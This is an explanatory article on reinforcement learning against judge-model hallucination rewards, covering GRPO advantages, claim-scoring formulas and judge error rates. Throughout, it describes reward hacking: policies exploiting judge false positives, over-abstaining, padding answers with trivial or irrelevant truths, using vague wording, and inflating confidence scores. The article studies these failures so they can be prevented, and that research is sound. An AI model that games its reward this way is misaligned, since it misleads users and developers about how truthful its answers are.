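# Training language models against a hallucination reward from a judge model: reward hacking, and the effect of a judge that shares the model's parameters

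## What a hallucination reward is and how it trains a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one fragment (a token) at a time, using probabilities learned from a very large body of text. This procedure does not check whether a sentence is true, and the models state falsehoods as fluently as facts. Researchers call such falsehoods hallucinations. One way to reduce them is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many questions, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable.

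A hallucination reward is a single number that scores an answer from the policy, the model being trained. It is computed from the verdicts of a judge, usually a second language model, and is higher when the judge finds fewer hallucinations. Because the reward depends on what the judge finds, it rises when the policy becomes more truthful, but also when the policy's errors become harder to spot or its answers contain less that could be wrong.

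### Two senses of the word

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes factuality hallucinations, which conflict with known facts, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from a source the user supplied. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates factuality hallucinations with a model that says Alan Turing was an American born in 1911, when he was an Englishman born in 1912.

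An answer can be a hallucination in one sense but not the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user supplies a document that places the latest Summer Olympics in Cape Town and asks where, according to the document, the 2024 Games took place. The model answers Paris, which is true but not supported by the document.

Bang and colleagues define "hallucination" more narrowly, as text that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. Under this definition, a model whose training data ends in 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, when it names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics. This distinction is reasonable for diagnosis but hard to use in a reward, because a judge normally cannot look up the policy's training data. Rewards therefore use a simpler definition, in which a hallucination is a claim that is false or that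 the given source or evidence does not support. A claim is one checkable statement taken from an answer.

A reward for hallucination in the source-based sense can be very simple. In *HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a judge reads the source and marks every stretch of the answer that the source doesn't support. An answer with no marks earns a reward of 1, and any other answer earns minus the fraction of its text that the judge marked.

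### Why a model does the judging

Answers in mathematics and programming are easy to test exactly. A checker can compare a final number with the known solution, and a computer can run a program to see whether it works. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that such rule-based checks require problems with accessible correct answers. A request like "write a short biography of Mary Wollstonecraft" has no single correct answer. Many different texts could satisfy it, and each may mix true and false statements.

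People can check these texts, but slowly. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites a figure of about nine minutes for a professional to check one model-written biography, and about $2,000 to check 505. Reinforcement learning generates answers far faster than people can check them. *DeepSeekMath* (DeepSeek, 2024), which introduced the training algorithm explained below, sampled 64 answers to every question. At nine minutes each, checking 64 biographies of one person would take more than nine hours.

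### One training step

The algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores several answers to one prompt and reinforces each according to how far its score exceeds the group's mean.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, use a hallucination reward on short factual questions. The program draws a batch of questions from the training set, and the policy writes several answers to each, with some randomness so that the answers differ. The judge accepts or rejects each answer. An accepted answer scores 1, a rejected answer scores 0, and an abstention, such as "I don't know", scores 0.5. GRPO then adjusts the policy's weights, and the adjusted policy answers the next batch. Yue and Vance repeat this for 120 steps, with 750 training questions per run.

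The adjustment depends on a quantity called the advantage, which GRPO computes for each answer:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the question asks for the capital of Yugoslavia, and the policy's four answers are Belgrade, Belgrade, Zagreb and Sarajevo. A judge that grades all four correctly scores them 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update makes the tokens of the two Belgrade answers more probable and those of the other two less probable.

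Implementations calculate the advantages differently. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation. The sample version, which here divides the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four, shrinks the advantages to about ±0.87. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which would give ±0.5.

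The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages on questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. If the scores are 1, 0, 0, 0, the accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If a fallible judge accepts one wrong answer and rejects the rest, that answer is therefore reinforced more strongly than it would be in an evenly split group.

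If all four scores are equal, either 1, 1, 1, 1 or 0, 0, 0, 0, each score equals the group mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. All four advantages are then zero, and the group gives no signal about which answer was better. This happens whether the judge accepted four correct answers or four wrong ones.

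In the original version of GRPO, every token of an answer receives the same advantage. This is harmless for a one-word answer, but in a biography with nine true sentences and one false one, a poor overall score also makes the model less likely to produce the true sentences. Wen and colleagues instead assign the verdict on each statement to the tokens that express it. Others keep one score per answer and focus on the formula that combines the verdicts on its claims.

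The objective also contains a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it was before training. The penalty's weight sets how far the policy can drift for a given gain in reward. *DeepSeekMath* used a weight of 0.04, and Yue and Vance used 0.2.

### What the judge sees

A judge always receives the question and the candidate answer. Liu and colleagues also allow for giving a scoring model other inputs, such as a reference answer or an external knowledge base, and these greatly affect how reliable the verdict is.

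A judge that sees the correct answer has the easiest task, because it only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. This often does not require a model. In Yue and Vance's experiments, the answer key is a program that compares strings of text. However, someone must write the correct answers beforehand, which mostly limits this kind of judge to short questions.

A judge can instead check claims against retrieved evidence. Tian and colleagues split a biography into claims and have a small language model check each one against Wikipedia. Chen and colleagues use web search results as the evidence. In Yu and colleagues' summarization task, the source text is the evidence, so the judge doesn't need to search. A judge that relies on retrieval can still be wrong if the search returns the wrong page or the judge misreads the right one.

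A reference-free judge receives only the question and the candidate answer, so it has to rely on what it learned in training. The five reference-free judges of Yue and Vance each return a probability that the answer is correct, and a threshold turns this probability into acceptance or rejection. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that such a judge scores how plausible an answer looks rather than whether it is correct. His evidence comes mainly from mathematics.

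"Reference-free" can have a different meaning in older papers. Tian and colleagues use it for a score that involves no verdict on the answer. They turn each claim into a question, ask a language model that question 20 times, and use the share of the most common reply as the score.

A self-judge is the same model as the policy, either a frozen copy or the live weights being trained. Like any other judge, it can work with or without evidence. In the method of Wen and colleagues, the policy judges its own statements with access to reference documents.

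### Counting the judge's mistakes

Two rates describe how good a judge is. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that the judge marks as correct. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it marks as correct. To compute either rate, a researcher needs a source other than the judge to determine which answers are correct. Ideally, this is a held-out check, a test against ground truth that neither the judge nor the policy sees during training.

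Zhou ran such a check on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with one small model (Qwen3-4B) as both policy and reference-free judge. He made the policy answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low on purpose. His rates before any training correspond to these counts per 1,000 answers, after rounding:

| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
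| Correct answers | 201 | 8 | 209 |
| Wrong answers | 515 | 276 | 791 |
| All answers | 716 | 284 | 1,000 |

The judge passes 201 of the 209 correct answers, a true-positive rate of about 0.96. The problem is that it also passes 515 of the 791 incorrect answers, a false-positive rate of about 0.65. Its acceptance rate, the share of all answers that it passes, is 0.72, while only 0.21 of the answers are correct. The difference of about 0.51 is the judge–truth gap.

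About seven in ten of the answers that this judge would reward are wrong. That share depends on the policy as well as the judge. If the policy had solved 800 of the 1,000 problems and the two rates had stayed the same, roughly 130 of some 900 passed answers would have been wrong. These figures are for arithmetic under artificial conditions and can't be applied to factual questions, but the same calculation works for any judge that accepts or rejects answers.

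The difference between the two rates, here 0.31, is the useful quantity for training because it is how much more reward a correct answer gets than a wrong one, on average. If it fell to zero, GRPO would still compute advantages from the judge's rewards, but those advantages would no longer favour correct answers on average.

### Two ways to hack the reward

Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects it to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper also reports a stricter formal definition, under which performance on the true objective must get worse as the model optimizes the imperfect reward. The first, looser definition is more practical here, because a training run that raises the reward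 without making the model more truthful has already failed.

A policy can hack a hallucination reward in two ways. The first is by making errors that the judge accepts. If the judge in the Yugoslavia example had accepted Zagreb, that answer would have received a positive advantage, and the update would have made it more probable. Over many steps, the policy shifts toward whatever wrong answers the judge tends to accept, whether or not it intends to deceive.

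The other form is an answer that says too little. Chen and colleagues observe that a model can state one correct fact much more easily than fifty, and that both answers have perfect factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are correct. In an early experiment, they asked their model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The extreme case is over-abstention, in which the policy declines questions it would have answered correctly, because a refusal contains no false claims. Wen and colleagues anticipated the problem and had the judge rate how informative each statement is, from one to five, so that refusals and very brief answers would lose reward.

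A stricter judge can catch more errors, but it can also make over-abstention worse. Yue and Vance tightened a reference-free judge until it accepted only about a third of the untrained policy's answers. After training against this judge, the policy answered "I don't know" to questions about the capitals of former states that it had previously answered correctly. Because the experiment used factual questions, this result does not have to be extrapolated from mathematics.

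### History: from preference pairs to online training

The earliest of these methods scored answers before training rather than during it. In FactTune, Tian and colleagues had a model write ten biographies of each of 355 well-known people, using 296 of those people for training. They computed the share of supported claims in each biography and, for every pair about the same person, marked the one with the higher share as preferred. They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other. With a 7-billion-parameter model, they reported a factual error rate in biographies 58% lower than that of Llama-2-chat, Meta's chat model of the time.

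Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, extended the idea from biographies to general instructions. They noticed that ordinary rewards for helpfulness favour long, detailed answers and so encourage more false claims. For instructions that call for facts, they therefore added training examples pairing the answer with the highest factual precision with the one with the lowest. In a pilot experiment, the untuned model's factual precision on biographies was 39.1%. It fell to 23.5% after training in which the preferred answers came from a model with access to a search system, but rose to 41.6% when both answers in each pair came from the model itself. Precision probably fell in the first case because the search-assisted answers contained facts the model did not know, and training on them taught it to produce such facts whether it knew them or not.

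Preference pairs also become outdated, since researchers collect them before training and the policy then changes. Online reinforcement learning avoids this by scoring fresh answers at every step. Wen and colleagues used it against hallucination in 2024, with an older algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). After DeepSeek's success with GRPO, more online methods appeared in 2025 and 2026, including *KARL* (2026) for questions at the edge of a model's knowledge and *HARPO* for faithfulness to a source. Chen and colleagues describe their method as the first online recipe for factuality in long answers, which seems to conflict with the earlier work of Wen and colleagues. They report hallucination rates an average of 23.1 percentage points lower across six benchmarks.

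It is uncertain whether moving to online training made models more truthful, though the sequence of papers suggests it did. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each of five methods, including FLAME and Chen and colleagues' method. Apart from two results on long answers, they found no significant improvement over the model without this training, and the choice between fixed pairs and online training made little difference. However, when they reproduced Chen and colleagues' original set-up, they could run only a tenth of the published training steps, so that set-up has not yet been independently tested at full length.

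## Scoring long answers claim by claim

The verdict on a one-word answer can serve directly as the reward. A biography may contain thirty statements, some true and some false, but GRPO still needs a single number for the whole answer. Most published methods judge the statements in much the same way but use different formulas to turn the verdicts into a number. Under each formula, the policy can raise its score without getting more facts right.

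### From text to verdicts

The usual pipeline extracts the claims, retrieves evidence, verifies each claim against the evidence, and combines the results. Suppose the policy writes: "Mary Wollstonecraft was born in London in 1759. She published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* in 1790." An extraction model breaks this into four claims: that Wollstonecraft was born in London, that she was born in 1759, that she wrote the *Vindication*, and that the *Vindication* appeared in 1790. It replaces "she" with the name because the verifier receives each claim without the surrounding sentences. A search program then fetches passages on each claim, and a verifying model checks the claim against them. Here it should support the first three claims and reject the last, since the book came out in 1792. The number of supported claims, S, is then 3, and the total number of claims, T, is 4.

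Chen, Kulikov and colleagues build their reward on VeriScore, a fact-checking program that extracts only verifiable claims and looks for evidence through Google Search. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model extracts and verifies the claims. The original program needed about two minutes per answer, which is too slow when training has to wait for the scores. They cut this to under five seconds by processing all sentences and claims in parallel, with 32 graphics processors devoted to judging.

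*Baichuan-M3* (2026), the technical report on a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan, describes another way to save time. Several answers to the same medical question make many of the same claims, so the training program stores each verdict and reuses it when an identical or similar claim comes up. As the store grew, the proportion of claims that already had a verdict rose from under 40% to around 80%, and external searches fell by about 85%. Reusing verdicts also introduces errors, because two claims that differ only slightly in drug dose can look similar enough to get the same verdict.

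Claim extraction also introduces errors. The Baichuan team trained an 8-billion-parameter extractor to imitate GPT-5, which was too slow to use during training. The small model recovered 73% of the claims that GPT-5 found, compared with 30% for an untuned model of the same size, and nearly half of the claims it extracted were not on GPT-5's list. S and T are therefore estimates, and the policy receives no penalty for a false statement that the extractor misses.

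Methods also differ in how they treat a claim when the search finds no evidence for or against it. VeriScore gives credit only for supported claims. Baichuan-M3 labels such claims "uncertain" but penalises them like refuted claims during training. Under both rules, the policy loses reward for a true statement about an obscure person if the search fails. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) penalises only contradictions, so an invented detail passes whenever no retrieved page addresses it.

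### One example under each formula

Suppose there are three answers to the same question. Answer A makes ten claims, seven supported and three false. Answer B makes only two of A's supported claims. Answer C adds twenty trivial truths to A, such as "London is a city in England", so it makes 30 claims, 27 of them supported and the same three false. Readers might reasonably disagree about whether A or B is better, depending on how much they value detail over safety, but there seems to be no good reason to prefer C to A.

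| Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| S/T | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| −(hallucinated claims)/T | −0.30 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| S/(1+T) | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| S/(1+T) + 0.01 × log(1+S) | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| S/(1+T) + 0.1 × log(1+S) | 0.84 | 0.78 | 1.20 |
| 1 if no claim is contradicted, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum over claims of (correct − 0.6) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 9.0 |
| The same sum, replaced by −1 if the answer fails a relevance check | 1.0 | 0.8 | −1.0 |

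(The logarithms are natural, the three false claims contradict the evidence, and in the last row only C fails the relevance check.)

Factual precision, S/T, favours both short answers and padded ones. Answer B scores highest because it leaves out every doubtful claim. Answer C scores higher than A because padding reduces its three errors from three tenths of the claims to one tenth.

The second formula, which *Baichuan-M3* criticises as naive, is written as a penalty, but it produces the same GRPO advantages as the first if every unsupported claim counts as a hallucination. In that case it equals S/T minus 1, and the constant disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean from every score.

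Chen, Kulikov and colleagues start from S/(1+T). They add the 1 to avoid dividing by zero when an answer contains no claims, but it also lowers the scores of short answers more than those of long ones: B drops from 1.00 to 0.67, and C only from 0.90 to 0.87. Amatya and colleagues, who reproduced the method and found filler claims and no clear gain in truthfulness, point out that this formula gives a higher score to an answer with more claims at the same precision. The term log(1+S) further rewards detail, but adds less for each additional supported claim. With a weight above about 0.03, it puts A ahead of B, but it can't put A ahead of C, because C has more supported claims.

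The all-or-nothing formula of Chen, Asai and colleagues removes the reward for padding, since C still contains A's errors and still scores 0. But it strongly favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 70% chance of passing, an answer with two claims passes 49% of the time and one with ten claims only about 3%.

The last two rows follow *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026). Each claim earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, minus a fixed 0.6, so a true claim is worth 0.4 and a false one −0.6. If the policy has a probability p of being right, stating the claim changes the expected reward by p − 0.6, which raises the reward only when the claim is more than 60% likely to be true. The rule handles doubtful claims sensibly, but it also rewards trivial ones, and C's twenty safe truths earn 8 points. Liu and Wang therefore give an answer −1 if an automatic check finds it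 irrelevant.

With that check in place, A ranks first, and the formula favours neither brevity nor padding in this example. A stays first only if the check catches C and the penalty per claim is low enough, because B overtakes A when the penalty exceeds 0.625.

### Fewer claims

The tendency towards short answers appears even without reinforcement learning. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write ten answers to each of about 3,000 synthetic questions, then fine-tuned it on the most precise answer to each. Average precision on six test sets rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, while the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. The new format, which made the model reason before answering, may explain part of that fall. For DPO, the researchers kept only preference pairs whose lengths differed by at most 10%, because otherwise the preferred answer would usually have been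 the shorter one and the model would have learned to be brief.

In online training, the usual remedy for short answers is to add a reward term for detail. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses the VeriScore reward as a baseline, explains that the detail and relevance terms were added to avoid degenerate solutions such as overly short responses. Chen, Asai and colleagues use no detail term and rely on the KL penalty instead. A policy that suddenly wrote two-sentence biographies would move far from the reference model and incur a large penalty.

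The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, two reasoning models from Alibaba, on real user requests that called for facts. The judge was Qwen3-32B, a larger model of the same family. It checked the whole answer for contradictions with eight retrieved passages in a single pass, without extracting claims, which let it process two to four times as many answers as the VeriScore pipeline. For the final test on biographies and other long answers, the researchers used GPT-4.1 models instead of the training judge to extract and verify claims.

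The share of incorrect claims in the 8-billion-parameter model's long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, a drop of 24.4 percentage points. The paper's abstract reports this as a relative reduction of 39.3%. The smaller model's share fell from 66.2% to 37.7%. On short questions, the same reward also led the policy to answer "I don't know" more often.

The binary reward made long answers more truthful than a VeriScore reward did, by a modest margin for the larger model (37.5% against 40.6% incorrect) and a clearer one for the smaller model (37.7% against 46.9%). The two rewards differed more in their effect on other skills. Across ten benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding, the larger model averaged 61.6 before training, 62.2 after training with the binary reward and 59.6 after training with VeriScore. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares open-ended answers,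 its score fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with the binary reward and to 42.2 with VeriScore. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, its score fell from 87.2 to 85.2 with the binary reward and rose to 88.7 with VeriScore.

The preserved skills are less impressive than they look, for two reasons. The researchers stopped training if any of these benchmarks fell by more than 10%, so they used the same tests to help choose the model and then to evaluate it. The VeriScore model fell 23% from its starting point on AlpacaEval, which suggests that the rule did not protect both runs equally. The description of the VeriScore run also mentions claim extraction and verification but no relevance score, and leaving out relevance is known to hurt answers in this way.

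Training reduced the average number of claims in a biography from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The trained model had mostly removed false statements, so its biographies were better even though they contained fewer claims.

The KL weight affects this outcome. In a separate comparison, the policy earned reward with brief, uninformative answers at a weight of 0.001 but not at 0.003. The main run with the larger model used 0.001 without collapsing in this way, so the safe weight may differ between models.

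An all-or-nothing reward can also leave GRPO with no learning signal, because every answer in a group scores 0 if each contains at least one error. The signal also disappears if every answer scores 1. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a policy with a binary check of the final decision that ignored the reasons given for it. The policy soon got the decision right every time, and 137 of 150 training steps produced no learning signal. That experiment used a task with an exact checker, not factual questions, but GRPO computes the learning signal the same way for both.

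### A price for every claim

A reward that only counted correct claims would encourage the policy to make as many claims as possible, because some might be true. To counter this, Liu and Wang subtract a fixed penalty for every claim, true or false. A penalty that is too high discourages even true claims. At 1.0, a true claim scores 0 and a false one scores −1, so the policy can't score higher than it would by making no claims, unless another part of the reward discourages silence. In their experiments, a penalty of 1.0 made the policy too conservative and reduced the share of relevant facts it covered. They chose 0.6 as the best compromise.

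CURE makes the policy reason about the question and then list its claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. Before introducing the fixed penalty, CURE trains the policy to produce relevant and verifiable claims, then uses DPO to bring its confidence into line with how often it is right. In the last stage, GRPO applies the claim reward only to the words of the claims and not to the confidence figures, so the policy can't raise its score by altering them.

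With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy per claim reached 84.4% on the test set FactBench, 90.2% on LongFact and 65.9% on biographies, compared with 77.1%, 79.4% and 47.1% for Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method. Coverage of relevant facts, measured on a fourth test set, stayed close to that of the untrained model.

Most of this improvement came before the last training stage, which used the fixed-cost reward. That stage raised accuracy from 82.5% to 84.4% on FactBench, from 89.8% to 90.2% on LongFact and from 64.7% to 65.9% on biographies. The comparison between methods is also slightly uneven, because CURE's policy lists its own claims, which go straight to the verifier, while a separate program extracts the claims from the other models' answers. These results support training a model to recognise its doubtful claims more than they support the fixed-cost formula.

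Liu and Wang also tried rewarding correct claims and adding a bonus for confidence scores that matched the verdicts. As training went on, most claims became correct, and about 95% of the policy's confidence scores exceeded 0.9. Because high confidence usually earned the bonus, the policy could do well without learning which claims deserved it.

### Padding with trivial or irrelevant truths

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of padding on factual questions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with several versions of their reward and measured factual precision, win rate, and the number of supported and unsupported claims per answer. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, judging helpfulness, chose the trained model's answer over the untrained model's. A win rate of 50% means that it chose each model's answers equally often.

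| Reward in training | Precision (%) | Supported | Unsupported | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| S/(1+T) | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| S/(1+T) and detail (weight 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| S/(1+T) and relevance (0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| S/(1+T), detail (0.01) and relevance (0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| S/(1+T), detail (0.1) and relevance (0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

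The model in the third row has the highest precision and far more supported claims than the untrained model, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37% of the time. A researcher who looked only at factual measures would still choose it. When the researchers read its answers, they found correct but general statements that had little to do with the question. The reward for detail, added to stop the model from saying too little, had encouraged it to include irrelevant statements.

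The remedy is to include a relevance score in the reward. A frozen copy of Llama-3.1-8B, the model that the policy started from, writes its own answer to the question and decides whether that answer or the policy's is better. The policy earns 0.1 if it wins and nothing otherwise. The final evaluation used GPT-4o and still showed a win rate above 50%, so the improvement was not limited to the small model's judgments.

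The 0.1 bonus looks small. It raises answer A's score under S/(1+T) from 0.64 to 0.74, but adding five trivial truths would raise the score to 0.75 even if A then lost the bonus. The bonus probably worked anyway because GRPO compares four answers to the same prompt from the same policy. These are likely to differ much less in length than A and C do, so 0.1 can decide between them. A larger reward for detail outweighs the bonus again. In the last row, supported claims rose to 44.2, but the win rate fell back below 50%.

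The researchers chose the version with relevance and no detail term as their main model. The 23.1-percentage-point reduction in hallucinations therefore comes from a two-part reward, although the paper presents a three-part one. Even without a reward for detail, the model stated 23% more supported claims than before training. DPO reached nearly the same precision, 67.8%, but its win rate was only 37.8%, so the main advantage of online training here was that the answers remained useful. All of these measurements rely on automatic judges. The researchers did not have people check the answers, because of the cost.

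Chen, Asai and colleagues saw the same behaviour in their own VeriScore run on Qwen3. The policy added correct but irrelevant information and replaced details with broad, trivially true statements. They then tested which part of their binary reward prevented this. Converting the VeriScore result into 1 or 0 at a threshold of one half did not help enough, because the score still depended on the style of the answer. When only contradicted claims counted as errors, the policy produced true statements that were less relevant. When the judge that had given the binary verdicts instead rated answers from 0 to 10, the policy adopted a style that this judge rated highly. In their experiments, a binary score prevented these problems only when the judge also assessed the answer as a whole and a single contradiction removed the entire reward.

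Padding also occurs outside factual questions. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* also trained a policy with a checker that tested whether an answer contained enough to justify its conclusion, but not whether it contained too much. The checker's score ended at 0.94, while the true score, which an exact checker computed throughout training, fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The policy had filled its answers with unnecessary material, which could not be detected from its reward.

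### Vague wording

A policy can also keep its claims relevant but make them too vague to be wrong. "Wollstonecraft wrote influential works in the late eighteenth century" is less likely to be wrong than a claim that names a book and a year. Under S/T both claims count equally, and the vague one may well pass a relevance check.

One remedy is to change the verifier's instructions. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the verifier to compare claims with a Wikipedia passage and to mark as unsupported both vague or general claims and specific details that the passage does not confirm. A vague claim then lowers the reward as much as an error does, so the policy has an incentive to make a claim only when it can get the details right.

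The rule penalizes general statements even when the evidence justifies nothing more specific. A model that writes "in the late eighteenth century" because it doesn't know the year is being honest, but a judge following this prompt would treat it like a model that invents a date. The prompt also leaves the judge to decide what counts as vague, and the policy could learn to exploit those decisions.

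### Baichuan-M3's weighted and gated penalty

The Baichuan team trained its previous model, Baichuan-M2, with a different kind of reward, based on rubrics. A rubric lists criteria that a good medical answer should meet, such as asking about a dangerous symptom. Once the model met the common criteria, training pushed it to add rarer clinical details for further points, and these were more often wrong. To counter this, the team first considered subtracting a penalty for the share of hallucinated claims. They saw that a model could game this penalty by diluting false claims with correct but low-value statements, or by answering so cautiously that its answers lose their medical value.

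Their solution changes both how the program counts claims and when the penalty applies. To count, it converts each claim into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups claims whose vectors are close together. One claim represents each group, so repeating a fact in different words adds nothing. Each representative then gets a weight, its highest similarity to any sentence in the answer. The penalty is:

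factuality penalty = −(total weight of refuted and uncertain claims) / (total weight of all claims)

If all weights are equal, answer A gets −0.30. If the twenty trivial truths in C are paraphrases of a single sentence, they count as one claim, the total is 11 instead of 30, and C gets −0.27, so padding gains very little. If they are twenty different truths, they count separately and C gets −0.10, the same as under the naive formula.

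The weights are meant to make errors in the central diagnosis count for more than errors in side remarks. But they measure how closely a claim matches some sentence of the answer, so a trivial true claim with its own sentence also gets a high weight. The formula therefore guards well against repetition but less well against varied trivia, so the rubrics must also help guard against trivia. Baichuan's program searches high-scoring answers for hidden faults, drafts new criteria to penalize them, and sends these to medical experts for approval. It retires a criterion once the policy no longer violates it.

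The gate decides how much of the penalty applies to a given answer:

total reward = task reward + gate × factuality penalty

The task reward is the rubric score, from 0 to 1. The gate rises with the task reward along an S-shaped curve. It is close to 0 below 0.75, 0.5 at 0.85, and close to 1 above 0.95. A weak answer therefore loses almost no reward for its hallucinations, which lets the policy learn to give good medical answers before factual accuracy begins to count.

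This arrangement can lower the total reward when an answer's task reward rises. Take an answer with a penalty of −0.30. If its task reward is 0.80, the gate is about 0.08 and the total is 0.78. If the task reward improves to 0.90 with the same penalty, the gate rises to 0.92 and the total falls to 0.62, so the policy is rewarded more for the worse answer. This can happen only when the penalty exceeds about 0.08 in size. Average hallucination rates in Baichuan's training runs were at or below that level, so the problem may be rare in practice, but it would occur more often with a less accurate model.

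Baichuan tested the method on its 235-billion-parameter model. When the model was trained without the factuality reward, a search-based verifier refuted 4.68% of its medical claims and could not settle another 3.64%. With the reward, these figures fell to 2.45% and 2.07%. The model's score on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, also fell, from 66.2 to 65.1. In medicine, nearly halving the refuted claims is worth losing about one point. However, the evaluation used a more careful version of the training pipeline, with GPT-5 extracting the claims and fresh searches for each one, so these figures would not include errors that both versions miss.

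A comparison of training runs gives some support to the gate and the new way of counting. With the task reward alone, the model's HealthBench score rose to about 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its hallucination rate rose to 8%. A constant penalty reduced hallucinations but severely lowered the HealthBench score. The full method reached a hallucination rate of about 3.5% with a HealthBench score of about 0.665. Because Baichuan changed the counting and the gate together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

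### Rewards for individual sentences of reasoning

All of these formulas score the finished answer. Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps, and a false step can lead to a wrong answer or go unnoticed when the answer is right. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, got wrong, and found that most of the errors came from incorrect reasoning steps. They suspected that training was partly responsible, because it rewarded only the final answer.

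The method splits the reasoning into sentences and compares each with the Wikipedia passages paired with the question. A sentence scores +1 if the passages imply it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The zero is needed because many sentences in the reasoning state no fact, such as "Wait, let me check that". The reward for the whole response is the average of the sentence scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. A response with a correct answer and five sentences that score +1, +1, +1, 0 and −1 gets 1 + 2/5 = 1.4.

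GRPO turns this reward into an advantage, which the method then adjusts for each sentence. Suppose the response has an advantage of +1. The supported sentences and the neutral one keep that value, but the false sentence gets −1, so the update makes it less likely even though it belongs to a successful response. In a response with a negative advantage, a true sentence gets a positive value and is no longer penalized for a false one. The adjustment has no effect when every response in a group earns the same reward, because the advantage is then zero and has no sign to change.

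A policy could raise an average over sentences by restating obvious facts from the evidence, just as C raises its precision with trivial truths. Li and Ng found that their model's responses were about as long as those of a model trained only on final answers, which is some evidence that it did not pad its reasoning heavily. It could still have replaced useful steps with obvious ones, since that need not change the length.

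They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 multi-step factual questions and 8,000 mathematical problems. HHEM-2.1, a small specialised model, checked the sentences. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 38.2% to 58.4% for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and from 26.4% to 41.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. On HaluEval, where the model has to recognise which of two given answers is correct, the Qwen model's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. HaluEval tests whether a model can spot hallucinations, and a model can improve at that without producing fewer of its own.

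Mathematics improved as well, with the Qwen model going from 65.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K, but most of the training data was mathematical problems, so this gain is weak evidence of the factuality reward's effect. Li and Ng's method also beat ordinary GRPO trained on the same data, a more relevant comparison, on both HaluEval and a harder mathematics test. Accuracy on HaluEval improved as the number of factual training questions rose to 2,000, but it was mediocre with 4,000 or 8,000. With 8,000, the mathematics results declined too.

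## Setting the reward for "I don't know"

On a short question, the policy either answers or abstains, whereas in a biography it can drop one doubtful claim and keep the rest. The reward for abstaining determines the probability of being correct above which an answer is worth giving. The policy learns to guess if this reward is too low and to abstain too often if it is too high.

### When answering pays

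Let c be the reward for a correct answer, w the reward for a wrong one and a the reward for abstaining, and let p be the policy's chance of being right on a particular question. Answering earns pc + (1 − p)w on average. A policy that maximises its reward therefore answers when

pc + (1 − p)w > a, or equivalently p > (a − w) / (c − w)

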